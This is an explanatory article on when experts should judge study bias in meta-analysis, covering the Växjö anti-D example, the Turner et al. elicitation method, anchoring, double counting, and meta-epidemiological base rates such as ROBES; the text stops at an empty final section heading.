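# Judging Bias Before Seeing the Results: Expert First Impressions in Evidence Synthesis, and the Risks of Anchoring and Overconfidence

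## What is being judged, and why the timing might matter

Evidence synthesis combines the results of several studies or other sources into one answer. Its best-known form, meta-analysis, takes a weighted average of the studies' results. Studies differ in how carefully researchers ran them and how closely they match the question at hand, so someone has to judge how far off each result may be. That person can judge before or after seeing the results, and existing methods differ on which it should be.

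Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009), in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, worked through a case of this kind, a Swedish study of pregnant women with Rhesus negative blood. If such a woman carries a Rhesus positive baby, she can develop antibodies that endanger her next pregnancy. Between 1973 and 1977 a hospital in Växjö gave these women an injection of anti-D immunoglobulin late in pregnancy to prevent this. The researchers compared them with other women from earlier unpublished research covering 1968 to 1977. Researchers call a comparison group like this "historical controls". Such comparisons can mislead because other things change over the years besides the treatment. Moroz, Wilson and colleagues (2014), in *Comparison of anticipated and actual control group outcomes in randomised trials*, give supportive care, the mix of patients and diagnostic criteria as examples.

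Suppose a reviewer must estimate how far the older controls could have distorted the Swedish result. She could work from the description of the design alone, or she could look up the result first. In the study, 2 of the 529 treated women developed antibodies, against 10 of the 645 controls, so the treated women had about a quarter of the controls' rate. Seeing this may well change her estimate of the distortion, although the design is the same.

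### Bias in the study and bias in the judge

Bias is a systematic difference between a study's estimate and the truth. Unlike chance error, it does not shrink as the study gets larger. It can make a treatment look better or worse than it is, though Cochrane, which produces a widely used handbook for reviews of health research, notes that some biases are trivially small.

Internal bias comes from flaws in how researchers carried out the study. In the Växjö study, the main worry is the controls. The published paper gives no criteria for who qualified as a control, and the researchers did not adjust for differences between the two groups. The study was also not blinded, so women or staff may have been more likely to report or treat bleeding in one group than in the other.

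External bias arises because a study addressed a somewhat different question from the one that matters now. The UK's National Institute for Clinical Excellence (NICE) wanted to know what would happen if British women were offered 500 units of anti-D at 28 weeks and again at 34. The Swedish women in the Växjö study had a single dose of 1,250 units, so even a flawless version of the study would have had this gap. *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* (Villner and Bottai, 2025) describes a common trade-off between internal and external bias. Randomised trials tend to have little internal bias but often restrict who can take part, so they are less like the real world, while observational studies tend to have the opposite strengths and weaknesses.

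Bias in a study is separate from the cognitive bias of the judge, the expert or analyst who gives an opinion about the study. A cognitive bias is a slant in that person's thinking, such as a habit of looking harder for flaws in unwelcome findings. Either bias can occur without the other. The two become connected when the judge's opinion is used to correct the study. Villner and Bottai warn that if the experts are wrong, the corrected summary will include their mistakes.

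### Odds ratios and the log scale

Most of the numbers in this field are ratios. The odds of an event are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. For the treated women in Växjö, the odds were 2/527, or 0.0038, and for the controls 10/635, or 0.0157. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 0.24. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups, and here a value below 1 favours the injection.

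The risk ratio is the same calculation with the whole group as the denominator (2/529 against 10/645), and it also comes to 0.24. The two ratios agree because the event is rare, and they differ more when events are common. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024), in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, note that a risk of 0.5 corresponds to odds of 1, but a risk of 0.95 corresponds to odds of 19.

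Halving the odds (a ratio of 0.5) and doubling them (a ratio of 2) are opposite effects of equal strength, so their average should be 1, which means no effect. Their ordinary average is 1.25. Statisticians therefore average the natural logarithms, −0.69 and +0.69, which gives 0, the log of 1. Higgins and colleagues use this example to explain why analysts nearly always work with ratios on the log scale.

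The log scale also turns correcting a bias into a subtraction. The Växjö odds ratio of 0.24 has a log of −1.42. Turner and colleagues pooled four judges' opinions about the biases that would be present even if the injection did nothing, and the corrected odds ratio was 0.39, with a log of −0.94. The correction is the difference between the logs, 0.48. This means the judges' pooled view was roughly that the study's shortcomings alone could have made a useless injection show an odds ratio of 0.62.

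### Ranking, direction and size

A reviewer's comment that a study "has a problem with its controls" is vague, and a judge may have to give any of several more precise answers.

The least demanding judgment is a ranking of which biases matter most. For Växjö, a judge might rank the choice of controls first, and put staff knowing the treatment when they assessed outcomes well below it. A ranking helps a team decide where to spend its time, but it can't be used to correct an odds ratio. Most standard checklists offer something close to a ranking, with labels such as "low" or "high" risk of bias. IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, cites a 2019 review that found 62 such tools for observational studies, and says that none of them can quantify a bias's direction or magnitude.

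The direction of a bias is whether it makes the treatment look better or worse than it is. Historical controls usually make it look better, because care tends to improve over time and earlier patients did worse for reasons unrelated to the new treatment. Moroz and colleagues tested this on 48 randomised comparisons in childhood cancer. They used the control-group outcomes that researchers had predicted from past experience when planning the trials as stand-ins for historical controls. The median ratio (values below 1 favour the new treatment) was 0.91 against the actual randomised controls and 0.78 against the predicted outcomes, so the predicted outcomes made the new treatments look better than they were.

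The same data show that knowing the usual direction of a bias is not enough to correct for it in a single study. The real controls did better than expected by 3.8 percentage points on average, but individual cases ranged from 23 points worse to 34 points better. In 12 of 47 cases the controls did worse than expected, so a historical comparison would have been unfair to the new treatment. Subtracting 3.8 points from every historically controlled study would often be a bad correction.

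The judge must also estimate the size of the bias and give a range. A judge who thinks the Växjö controls probably make the injection look better than it is might say that they could give an injection with no effect an odds ratio anywhere from 0.6 to 1.1. The middle of that range on the log scale is about 0.8. The range also needs a stated level of confidence. Turner and colleagues asked for 67% ranges, meaning that the judge believes the true value is twice as likely to be inside the range as outside it.

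Elicitation is a structured procedure for turning opinions into numbers like these. It usually produces a probability distribution, which spreads the judge's belief over the possible values. A prior distribution is one that describes an unknown quantity without drawing on the data the analyst is about to use. In a bias-adjusted meta-analysis, each study has a prior distribution for its bias. The centre of the distribution shifts the study's result, and its width reduces the study's weight. In Växjö, the correction moved the odds ratio from 0.24 to 0.39 and widened the 95% confidence interval, the usual allowance for chance error, from 0.05–1.10 to 0.05–3.04.

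Villner and Bottai list opinion, outside data and statistical modelling as possible sources for these distributions, but relevant data rarely exist for every study in a synthesis, so opinion has to fill the gaps. The best way to collect it is less settled than the formal procedures suggest. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* (2021) reviewed the options and found that almost every choice of method lacked empirical support.

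### Anchoring, overconfidence and hindsight

Psychologists have names for three ways in which a judge's numbers can go wrong.

Anchoring occurs when a number people considered earlier pulls their later estimate toward it. They start from that number and adjust too little. *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review* (2024) explains that the number can be irrelevant to the question or come from a person's own unfinished calculation.

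Overconfidence has several meanings. When judges give ranges, it means that the ranges contain the truth less often than the judges say they will. If a judge gives a hundred 67% ranges, about 67 should contain the truth. If only 40 do, the ranges are too narrow. Psychologists call this overprecision, to distinguish it from overrating one's ability or one's standing among others (*Overestimating the Self, Outranking the Group*).

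Hindsight bias is people's tendency to think, once they know an outcome, that they would have predicted it. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, describe it as the feeling that the outcome was always likely. A reviewer who has read the Växjö result may sincerely believe she would have expected it from the design.

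### The dilemma

Suppose a reviewer judges the bias only after seeing the study's result. From the design alone, she would have said that the older controls could produce an odds ratio of 0.8 (−0.22 on the log scale). But after seeing the study's odds ratio of 0.24, she thinks it is too good to be true and says 0.5 (−0.69). The corrected odds ratio is 0.30 with her first figure and 0.48 with her second. A reviewer who hopes that the injection works might instead judge the design too leniently. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* (2023) cites research finding that people rate scientific methods more harshly when they dislike the results, and that peer reviewers rate findings more favorably when they fit their own beliefs.

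Seeing the results first also creates a statistical problem, even for a reviewer with no stake in the answer. If her estimate of the bias already reflects the result, and she then uses it to correct that result, she counts the same data twice, and her distribution for the bias is no longer a prior. A related problem can arise within a study. In the simulations of *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls* (2026), choosing historical controls after seeing their outcomes biased the estimated effect and produced more false positives, especially when there was more freedom in the choice.

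Still, a reviewer who judges bias without seeing the results loses useful information. In *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation* (1976), Peto and Pike accepted that historical controls may be enough if a new treatment cures almost everyone who would previously have died. A drift in routine care seems unlikely to have the same effect. Strictly, the reviewer can use the size of the effect to judge whether a given bias would matter, but not how large the bias is. These two questions are easy to confuse in practice, and some tools ask both. For *Chronotype differences in the risk of cancers, diabetes mellitus*, a 2026 meta-analysis of shift workers, two reviewers used a tool called ROBINS-E, which required them to rate the risk of each bias, predict its direction, and say whether it was serious enough, given the size of the estimated effect, to threaten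 the conclusion. They needed to see the results to make the last judgment.

Judging bias early keeps the study's result from influencing the estimate, but the reviewer may then revise that estimate too little. Imagine that she writes down 0.8 after a first look at the Växjö design. An hour later she notices that the researchers excluded some women from the treated group after the study had begun. A better figure would be 0.6, but she writes 0.75 because she has already written 0.8. If her original range was also too narrow, she has less reason to think that it needs changing.

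This could come from judging early or from judging fast, which often go together but need not. A judge can spend hours on a study's methods with the results hidden, at least if she does not already know them from her own work in the field. A "first gut feel" is an opinion that the judge records quickly and without calculation. The phrase is a description rather than the name of an established method. Such an opinion fits what the National Academies' *Helpful Shortcut or Harmful Bias?* (2026) calls intuition, an immediate understanding that involves no conscious reasoning and tends to serve people well where they have a lot of expertise.

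Waiting for the results doesn't free a reviewer from anchors either, because she then judges bias with the published figure of 0.24 in front of her. The choice of when to judge is partly a choice of which number she sees first.

One position is that she should record her opinion of each bias before she sees any results, so that the results cannot shape it. Another is that she should start from data on how large such biases have typically been in past studies. A third is that she should judge with the results in view, because a bias matters only in relation to the effect it might explain away. A review team can also combine these approaches, for instance by asking for one figure while the results are hidden and a second once they are known.

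## The case for judging bias before seeing the results

Turner and colleagues, whose paper supplied the Växjö example, make the most developed argument for judging bias first. They begin by criticising ordinary practice. Most systematic reviews grade the quality of their studies, but only about half use the grades, mostly in side analyses. Reviewers usually set a minimum standard, drop the studies below it and pool the rest as if they had no bias. NICE, for example, had eleven relevant studies of anti-D but based its main conclusions on two, which together gave an odds ratio of 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.65).

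That approach also involves judgement. Discarding nine studies treats them as worthless, and pooling the other two uncorrected assumes that they have no bias. Nobody had to defend these assumptions because nobody wrote them down. Turner and colleagues proposed keeping every usable study and correcting each one by an amount that a panel of judges had recorded. The judges' opinions then enter the calculation directly, so it matters what the judges knew when they formed them.

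### From a question to a range

The team first defines its target question by specifying the patients, treatment, comparison and outcome. For NICE, these were British women, the two 500-unit injections, usual care alone, and whether antibodies would affect a later pregnancy.

The team then writes a mini-protocol for an idealised version of each study, which repeats the study without its flaws and need not be practical or even ethical. For Växjö, the idealised study compares Rhesus negative women who had Rhesus positive babies at that hospital. The treatment is one dose of 1,250 units at 32 to 34 weeks, and the antibody test is eight months after the birth. Differences between the real study and the idealised one are internal biases, and differences between the idealised study and NICE's question are external biases. Without the idealised study, the two are hard to separate. If a study had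 recruited older women for one group than for the other, and neither group resembled British patients, a judge would struggle to say how much of the bias was internal and how much was external.

Assessors can judge external bias before seeing the results, because they need only the mini-protocol and the target question, neither of which contains results. Turner and colleagues say that assessors could, and even should, do this half of the work without knowing the findings.

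Next, one person completes a checklist for each study. The internal part covers how the groups differed at the start, how staff treated them differently, who dropped out, how researchers measured the outcome, and anything else that looks suspicious. The external part covers the population, treatment, control and outcome. For Växjö, the checklist revealed an easily missed problem. The published totals count women who gave birth, but the antibody test came eight months later, so there were probably unreported dropouts. The panel meets to clear up misunderstandings and agree on the checklist. Each judge then works alone, so that a forceful colleague can't influence the numbers.

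For each internal bias, the judge estimates what apparent effect the flaw might produce if the treatment had no effect in this study, leaving chance aside. She first rates the severity as none, low, medium or high, once for bias towards the treatment and once for bias towards the control. She then marks a 67% range on a printed scale, since people tend to be better at judging moderate ranges than near-certain ones. As a guide, a low bias has a limit between 0.9 and 1, a medium one between 0.7 and 0.9, and a high one below 0.7.

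The wording of the question helps keep the result out of the answer. The judge has to imagine a useless treatment, so the effect the researchers reported is irrelevant.

Some biases do depend on how well the treatment works. A larger dose than NICE planned, for example, will exaggerate the benefit only if there is one. Turner and colleagues call these biases proportional, as opposed to additive. The judge estimates them as a proportion, which she can do without knowing the study's result. If she thinks the dose inflated the effect by 20%, a log odds ratio of −1.2 becomes −1.0, and one of −0.6 becomes −0.5.

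In their 2025 review of the field, Villner and Bottai still describe the target question, the mini-protocol and the two comparisons as the general procedure for handling differences between studies.

### From a range to a correction

The printed scale has 1 in the middle and runs down towards 0 on both sides. A mark at 0.7 on the left means that the bias could make a useless treatment show a ratio of 0.7. A mark at 0.7 on the right means an equally strong bias the other way, a ratio of 1/0.7, or 1.43. Call the left-hand limit a and the right-hand limit b. In a normal distribution about two-thirds of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the mean, so Turner and colleagues read the 67% range, on the log scale, as the mean plus or minus one standard deviation. That gives

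μ = (log a − log b) / 2

σ = −(log a + log b) / 2

where μ is the expected bias and σ its standard deviation. Take the judge whose range for the older controls at Växjö ran from 0.6 to 1.1. Her limits are a = 0.6 and b = 1/1.1 = 0.91. The expected bias is −0.21, equivalent to an odds ratio of 0.81, with a standard deviation of 0.30.

The analyst adds up the expected biases for each study. She also adds up their variances (the squared standard deviations), which assumes that the biases are independent of one another. For additive biases, the model for study i is

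y_i ~ f(θ + μ_i(internal) + μ_i(external), s_i² + σ_i²(internal) + σ_i²(external) + τ²)

Here y_i is the study's result on the log scale, θ is the true effect that NICE wants to know, and f(m, v) is any distribution with mean m and variance v, not necessarily a bell curve. The variance from chance error in the study is s_i², and τ² is the variance from unexplained differences between studies. To estimate θ, the analyst subtracts the expected biases from each result and averages the results, weighting each study by 1 divided by its total variance. Proportional biases need extra terms that multiply θ.

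Allowing for a range of possible bias reduces the information a trial provides. In a small trial with 10 events in each arm and a rare outcome, the variance of the log odds ratio is about 1/10 + 1/10 = 0.2, so the standard error is 0.447. If a judge marks 0.7 on both sides, the expected bias is zero, σ is 0.357 and its square is 0.127. The total variance rises to 0.327 and the standard error to 0.572, an increase of 28%. The trial then provides as much information as one with 6.1 events per arm. With a range of 0.9 on both sides, the equivalent would be 9.5 events per arm, and with 0.5 it would be 2.9.

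The same range reduces a large study's weight far more. With 100 events per arm, the chance variance is only 0.02, and adding 0.127 reduces the study to the equivalent of about 14 events per arm. Even an infinitely large study would be equivalent to no more than about 16. The judge's opinion therefore matters most for large studies, which otherwise look the most convincing, and this is a good reason to care how she forms it. Among the anti-D studies, the correction for additive bias affected the largest one most, almost doubling its standard error and removing about three-quarters of its effective events.

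With several judges, the analyst corrects each study under each judge's opinions separately, then takes the median of the corrected estimates and the median of their standard errors. Because the opinions are pooled only at this stage, it does not matter if one judge files a problem under drop-outs and another under "other". The median represents a typical judge and limits the influence of extreme ones. If four judges put a bias at −0.2, −0.3, −0.4 and −1.5, the median is −0.35, whereas the mean would be −0.6. However, the median does not reflect how large the fourth judge thought the bias was, and the disagreement does not widen the interval. Turner and colleagues recommend showing the results for each judge separately when opinions diverge.

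### What the correction did to the anti-D evidence

Turner and colleagues applied all this to eight of the eleven studies. They left out one that gave no denominator for its control rate and two that reused another study's controls. The table shows the results. "Effective events" are the numbers of events that a large, unbiased study of a rare outcome would need in each arm to give the same odds ratio with the same uncertainty.

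| | Uncorrected | Corrected for additive biases | Corrected for all biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Växjö: odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.24 (0.05–1.10) | 0.39 (0.05–3.04) | 0.37 (0.03–4.68) |
| Växjö: effective events, treated group | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Växjö: effective events, control group | 8.5 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| Eight studies: odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.28 (0.17–0.46) | 0.29 (0.14–0.57) | 0.25 (0.11–0.56) |
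| Eight studies: effective events, treated group | 19.7 | 10.4 | 7.0 |
| Eight studies: effective events, control group | 70.8 | 36.1 | 28.5 |

For Växjö, the width of the corrected interval implies a pooled standard deviation of about 0.7 on the log scale for the total additive bias. The 67% range is therefore an odds ratio of about 0.3 to about 1.3, which means the judges thought the study's flaws could plausibly produce most of the apparent benefit, or could have hidden some of it.

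The combined result changed much less. Correcting for all biases moved the odds ratio from 0.28 to 0.25, slightly further from no effect, and almost tripled its variance, but the injection still clearly worked. Using one judge's opinions at a time gave odds ratios of 0.26, 0.25, 0.26 and 0.31. The fourth judge's result differed mostly because of a single study.

This stability comes partly from the model, which treats the biases in different studies as independent. Turner and colleagues accept that they probably are not, so the studies should have been given less weight. Five of the eight studies used historical controls, and a panel that underestimates the bias these can cause will make the same mistake five times. Averaging the studies will not remove that mistake. Hiding the results would not prevent it either, because the panel could misjudge historical controls just as badly without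 seeing the results.

### The judges had read the papers

The four judges also wrote the paper, and they came from only two disciplines, biostatistics and obstetric medicine. They read the original studies alongside the checklists before marking their ranges, so the best-known example of the method did not achieve the blinding its authors recommend.

Turner and colleagues call it "desirable" to assess internal biases blind, and suggest that a third party could conceal the results in each publication. But they acknowledge that judges who work in a closely related field may already know the results. They say that even these judges should certainly not base their opinion of an additive bias on the size of the observed effect or on its chance error. It is hard for anyone, including the judges themselves, to tell whether they have followed this rule. However, Turner and colleagues offered the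 anti-D analysis as a demonstration of the method, not as a definitive answer.

### Counting the same result twice

The reason for the rule is statistical, and it would apply even to a perfectly rational judge. An ideal Bayesian, who revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, ends with the same beliefs whether she reads the methods or the results first. The error occurs when she reports an opinion that the result has already changed and the analyst enters it as if it were a prior.

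Suppose that, before seeing a study, a judge thinks the true log odds ratio, θ, is about −0.4 and the study's bias is about −0.1. She describes her uncertainty about them with normal distributions whose variances are 0.16 and 0.09, respectively. The study's chance variance is 0.15. She therefore expects the study's estimate to be about −0.5, with a total variance of 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.15 = 0.40. The study's actual estimate is −1.4, an odds ratio of 0.25.

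The result is 0.9 lower than she expected, and Bayes' rule divides that difference among the possible causes in proportion to their variances. The true effect accounts for 40% of it (0.16/0.40), bias for 22.5%, and chance for the rest. Her estimate of the true effect therefore falls by 0.36, to −0.76, and her estimate of the bias falls by 0.20, to −0.30. The variance of her opinion about the bias falls from 0.090 to 0.070. She is right to update her opinion about the bias, because a startlingly good result is some evidence that a study is biased.

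Suppose the analyst asks about the bias only at this point. The judge honestly answers −0.30, with a variance of 0.070. The analyst mistakes this for a prior and repeats the calculation. The expected result is now −0.70, the surprise shrinks to −0.70, and the total variance is 0.38. The calculation attributes 0.16/0.38, or 42%, of this smaller surprise to the true effect, so the estimate of that effect ends at −0.69 instead of −0.76. The analyst has discounted the study twice, once through the judge's opinion and once through the formula. The estimate is therefore too close to the judge's initial belief and slightly too certain, with a variance of 0.093 instead of 0.096.

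As odds ratios, the two answers are 0.50 and 0.47. This difference would rarely change a decision, but it grows as studies get more precise. If the chance variance were 0.01, the correct answer would be −0.95 and the double-counted one −0.81.

It is also larger in the method of Turner and colleagues, which uses no prior distribution for the true effect and just subtracts the estimated bias from the result. The corrected log odds ratio is −1.4 + 0.1 = −1.3 under the judge's original opinion and −1.4 + 0.3 = −1.1 under her revised one, or odds ratios of 0.27 and 0.33. Someone with no view about how well the injection works could learn nothing about the bias from a single result, since any result might be the effect of the injection. The judge revised her opinion only because she had such a view, so reporting the revised figure brings her beliefs about the treatment into an analysis that was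 supposed to leave them out.

Writing down a judge's opinion before they see the result is much simpler than correcting for their revised beliefs afterward, though an analyst could in principle do that. She could ask for the judge's complete set of revised beliefs, including how they now depend on each other, since the more of the result the judge attributes to bias, the less they can attribute to the treatment. She could skip the formula and accept the judge's −0.76. Or she could ask what the judge would have said before seeing the result, but hindsight bias makes people bad at answering that.

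Judging bias before seeing the results also makes the opinion easier to defend. For politically sensitive decisions, Turner and colleagues suggest that interested parties approve the panel in advance and that the team publish the completed checklists and bias ranges. Critics can still dispute a range, but they can't say the judges chose it to produce a particular answer if the judges recorded it before they knew the results.

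Double counting also weakens one of the method's own checks. Before correction, the results of the eight anti-D studies differed by slightly more than chance would explain, with an estimated τ² of 0.05. After correction, the estimate was 0. Turner and colleagues treat such a fall as a gauge of how well the panel has dealt with the biases. But a panel that knew nothing about bias might simply blame it for 15% of every departure from the result it expected. Subtracting these supposed biases would pull all the studies 15% closer to a common value and cut the variance of their results by 28%. In the real analysis, correcting for additive biases cut that variance by 27%.

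The match is a coincidence, and real differences in design may well explain the fall. The correction also roughly doubled the typical uncertainty within each study, which by itself makes studies look more compatible. Still, when judges have seen the results, nobody can tell whether they understood the biases or were just explaining away outliers. Closer agreement between the corrected results would be real evidence of understanding if the judges had assessed the biases before seeing the results.

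### Whether later panels did better

In *Routine Antenatal Anti-D Prophylaxis in Women Who Are Rh(D) Negative*, Turner, Lloyd-Jones and colleagues (2012) repeated the exercise on ten studies, this time to inform clinical practice. Three biostatisticians and an obstetrician judged the internal biases, and four people familiar with anti-D judged the external ones. The pooled odds ratio rose from 0.25 (0.18 to 0.36) to 0.28 after correction for internal biases, and to 0.31 (0.17 to 0.56) after correction for both.

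The panel's expertise suited the task better, but the paper reports no attempt to hide the results. This was a missed chance, because a separate panel for external bias could have worked from the mini-protocols alone. Hiding the results might not have helped much with this panel, though, since anti-D specialists are the people most likely to know the findings already.

The follow-up also allows a comparison between panels, because without the two studies with reused controls it covers the same eight studies as in 2009. The uncorrected odds ratio for those eight was 0.28. The first panel's corrections lowered it to 0.25, while the second panel's raised it to 0.31 (0.16 to 0.61). Judgements about the dose and timing of the injections may partly explain the difference, since the first panel had said it trusted those least. Both results support giving the injection and their intervals overlap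 almost completely, so the difference mattered little here, but in a closer case the choice of panel could have changed the conclusion.

Other teams used the method for questions that weren't about treatments. Thompson, Ekelund and colleagues (2010), in *A proposed method of bias adjustment for meta-analyses of published observational studies*, applied it to six studies of physical activity and later changes in children's body fat. Their judges avoided discussing how serious any bias was until they had marked their ranges. This kept them from being swayed by one another's opinions, but they had all read the papers and so knew the results. Adjusting for bias hardly changed the pooled correlation, which went from −0.04 to −0.01. To test the method properly, Thompson and colleagues suggested applying it to studies that came before a large definitive one and checking whether the corrected answer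 matched.

*Objectively Measured Physical Activity and Fat Mass in Children* (Wilks, Sharp and colleagues, 2011) reported the same six studies for a public health audience. A companion paper, *Dietary energy density and adiposity* (Wilks, Mander and colleagues, 2011), examined diet. Both papers describe the method as quantifying biases "independently of the results", but in both, the judges discussed each study report at a meeting before giving their numbers.

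This matters in the diet paper because the correction was large. The paper examined whether children who eat food with more calories per gram go on to gain more fat. The correction raised the correlation from 0.06 (0.01 to 0.11) to 0.17 (−0.11 to 0.45), nearly tripling the estimate but widening the interval to include zero. Wilks and colleagues took the larger figure as increased support for policies to reduce the energy density of children's diets.

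They may have been right about the biases. For example, the specialists thought that one study's differences from the target question had probably weakened the association, which is reasonable when the study is of adult women and the question is about children. But the authors contributed to the bias assessments, and the panels could see the published findings. A sceptic could suspect that the corrections reflected what the judges hoped to find, and the judges could not answer with a record made before they saw the results, because they had none.

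Two later projects kept the results from the judges. Rhodes, Savović and colleagues (2019), in *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta‐analysis*, recruited 12 review authors and methodologists and withheld the original papers so that the results could not influence them. The judges worked from summary sheets that described each trial's design, size, participants and outcomes, and rated its methods, with quotations to support the ratings. Turner, Rhodes and colleagues (2020), in *Agreement was moderate between data-based and opinion-based assessments of biases*, gave six experts similar summaries, without estimates of the treatment's effect, and asked which trial in each pair was more biased.

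The concealment was not quite complete, because the sheets in both projects gave the sample size, which is a clue to the chance error that judges are supposed to disregard. This is a minor flaw compared with showing them the effect itself.

Hiding the results took fairly little work in these cases, because Cochrane reviewers had already described the trials' methods in standard tables. For older, poorly reported studies like the one from Växjö, someone would have to write such summaries from scratch, which would add to an already slow process. Turner and colleagues estimated that each checklist takes at least three hours to complete, and that each judge then needs about two hours per study. For eight studies and four judges, that comes to nearly 90 hours. The two blinded projects show that concealment is workable, but neither included a group that saw the results, so evidence of its benefits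 has to come from trials of blinded assessment.

### Stating a limit instead of a range

In *Bias-aware meta-analysis*, Zou and Ding (2026) propose an alternative that requires much less from the judges because it doesn't use distributions for bias. They assume only that no study's bias exceeds some limit in either direction, and calculate how high that limit must be before the confidence interval includes the value for no effect. They call this the maximum bias for significance.

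Their formula is easy to apply to the eight anti-D studies. The ordinary weighted average of the log odds ratios is −1.22, with a standard error of 0.23. If every study could be biased by the same amount in the same direction, the 95% interval would reach zero at a bias of about 1.22 − 1.645 × 0.23, or 0.85. So the evidence for the injection fails only if bias alone could have produced an odds ratio of about 0.43 in all eight studies.

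This avoids having to guess the average bias or mark dozens of ranges. But someone still has to decide whether 0.43 is believable, and Zou and Ding advise checking the threshold against the plausible range of the bias. A reviewer who sees the threshold first can talk herself into whichever answer supports the conclusion she prefers. If she has already written down the largest bias she would believe, given only the designs, she only has to compare two numbers. The 2009 panel's range for Växjö reached down to about 0.3, so its judges would have found a bias of 0.43 quite believable in that one study. The same bias is much harder to believe in all eight studies at once, one of which was a randomised trial.

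## The case for showing judges how large such biases usually are

A judge who marks a range on the printed scale that Turner and colleagues designed needs some idea of how large such biases usually are. She may be sure that nurses who knew which patients had the new treatment could have biased the results, yet have no idea whether this usually makes an odds ratio 5% or 50% too low. Hiding the study's result doesn't give her that information. When Rhodes and colleagues asked their 12 judges how difficult the unaided task had been, 5 of the 11 who replied rated it four out of five.

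A judge can instead start from measurements. Researchers have compared the results of thousands of flawed and sound trials, so she can look up how much they usually differ, then decide whether the study she is assessing is better or worse than usual. She can do this before seeing the study's result, because the figures come from other studies.

### How researchers measure a bias

Researchers can't measure the bias in a single trial without knowing the treatment's true effect. But many meta-analyses contain both flawed and sound trials of the same treatment, so researchers can estimate bias by comparing the two groups, an approach called meta-epidemiology. They divide the odds ratio from the flawed trials by the odds ratio from the sound ones to get a ratio of odds ratios. The treatment's true effect should be about the same in both groups, so it cancels out. If a low odds ratio favours the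 treatment, a ratio of odds ratios below 1 means the flawed trials made it look better.

A single meta-analysis is usually too small to measure such a bias. *Investigating and dealing with bias in randomised trials and meta-analyses* gives the example of trials comparing clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia, with other antipsychotics. In 16 trials, allocation concealment was inadequate or unclear, so staff enrolling patients might have foreseen who would get which drug. In five, it was adequate. The odds ratio in the first group was 0.66 times that in the second, but the 95% interval for this ratio ran from 0.31 to 1.41, so the weaker trials could have greatly exaggerated the benefit or understated it. Researchers therefore repeat the comparison across many meta-analyses and average the ratios.

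ROBES (Risk of Bias in Evidence Synthesis) is the largest study to use Cochrane reviewers' routine ratings in this way. *Association Between Risk-of-Bias Assessments and Results of Randomized Trials in Cochrane Reviews* (Savović, Turner and colleagues, 2017) reports its analysis of 228 meta-analyses containing 2,443 randomised trials. For each of four possible flaws, the study compared trials that reviewers had rated as low risk with those rated high or unclear. The intervals in the table are credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals.

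| Possible flaw | Ratio of odds ratios (95% interval) | Adjusted for the other three flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence generation (how researchers produced the random order) | 0.91 (0.86–0.98) | 0.95 (0.88–1.03) |
| Allocation concealment | 0.92 (0.86–0.98) | 0.96 (0.88–1.03) |
| Blinding | 0.87 (0.80–0.93) | 0.88 (0.81–0.94) |
| Incomplete outcome data (such as drop-outs) | 0.98 (0.92–1.05) | 1.01 (0.94–1.09) |

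Problems with randomisation or blinding were associated with an exaggeration of roughly 10%. A treatment with an odds ratio of 0.70 in sound trials would show one of about 0.63 in typical flawed trials. A judge whose ranges for the bias from such flaws routinely centre on 0.7 has good reason to reconsider, as does one who always marks down trials for drop-outs.

The average is a poor guide to the bias in any one trial. In trials that lacked blinding and had subjectively assessed outcomes, such as pain or depression, the average ratio was 0.83, but the bias varied considerably between trials and between meta-analyses, with estimated standard deviations of 0.22 and 0.19 on the log scale. Together with the uncertainty about the average, these imply a 67% range of about 0.6 to 1.1 for the bias in a new trial of this type, which is still wide but is based on data.

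### How far to trust the averages

Trials with one flaw tend to have others. In ROBES, the odds that a trial had a low-risk rating for allocation concealment were about ten times higher if it also had one for sequence generation. Adjusting for the other flaws roughly halved the apparent bias from each of these two, and the intervals then included 1. The figure for blinding barely changed, but it is also open to doubt, because the average ratio for unblinded trials was 0.83 when the outcome was death, the same as for subjective outcomes. Staff who know the treatment can misjudge a patient's pain much more easily than whether the patient has died. They might also care for the two groups differently, but other weaknesses of unblinded trials probably explain some of the apparent bias in the death results.

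*Label-invariant models for the analysis of meta-epidemiological data* (Rhodes, Mawdsley and colleagues, 2017) found that trials with fewer than 100 participants gave effects 15% larger on average than bigger trials in the same meta-analysis. That difference is larger than ROBES found for any of its four flaws, even though a small sample isn't an error of conduct.

The ratings are also rough. For allocation concealment, reviewers rated only 6% of the ROBES trials as high risk and 52% as unclear, so the "flawed" group consists mostly of trials that didn't describe how they concealed allocation. Many different reviewers made the ratings, and *Risk of bias judgments for random sequence generation in Cochrane systematic reviews* (2019) found that such judgments often didn't follow Cochrane's own handbook. Savović and colleagues suspect that such errors make the measured bias smaller than the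 true bias.

The base rate could also be wrong in the other direction. Cochrane reviewers normally rate a trial after reading the whole paper, including the results. If they look harder for flaws when an effect seems too good to be true, the trials they mark down will show larger effects even where the flaws didn't bias the result. The base rate would then reflect the influence of results on reviewers' judgments, which judging early is meant to prevent.

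Researchers disagree about whether a lack of blinding produces an average bias to report. In *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) studied 1,153 trials from 142 meta-analyses, using the publications and sometimes writing to the trial authors to find out who had been blinded. The ratio for unblinded patients was 0.91 (interval 0.61 to 1.34) where patients reported their own outcomes, and the ratio for unblinded observers was 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) where observers assessed subjective outcomes. Moustgaard and colleagues concluded that blinding might matter less than people think, or that their method might have missed its effect, and they advised trialists to keep blinding.

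The best evidence that the bias is real comes from trials in which both blinded and unblinded assessors recorded the outcome. Because both assessed the same trial, differences in size or randomisation cannot explain a gap between their results. In *The impact of blinding on trial results*, Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023) pooled three studies of such trials, 83 trials in all, and found a ratio of 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92), close to the ROBES figure. They found no within-trial comparisons of yes-or-no outcomes for patients and care staff, so those base rates remain much less certain.

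### Applying an old average to a new trial

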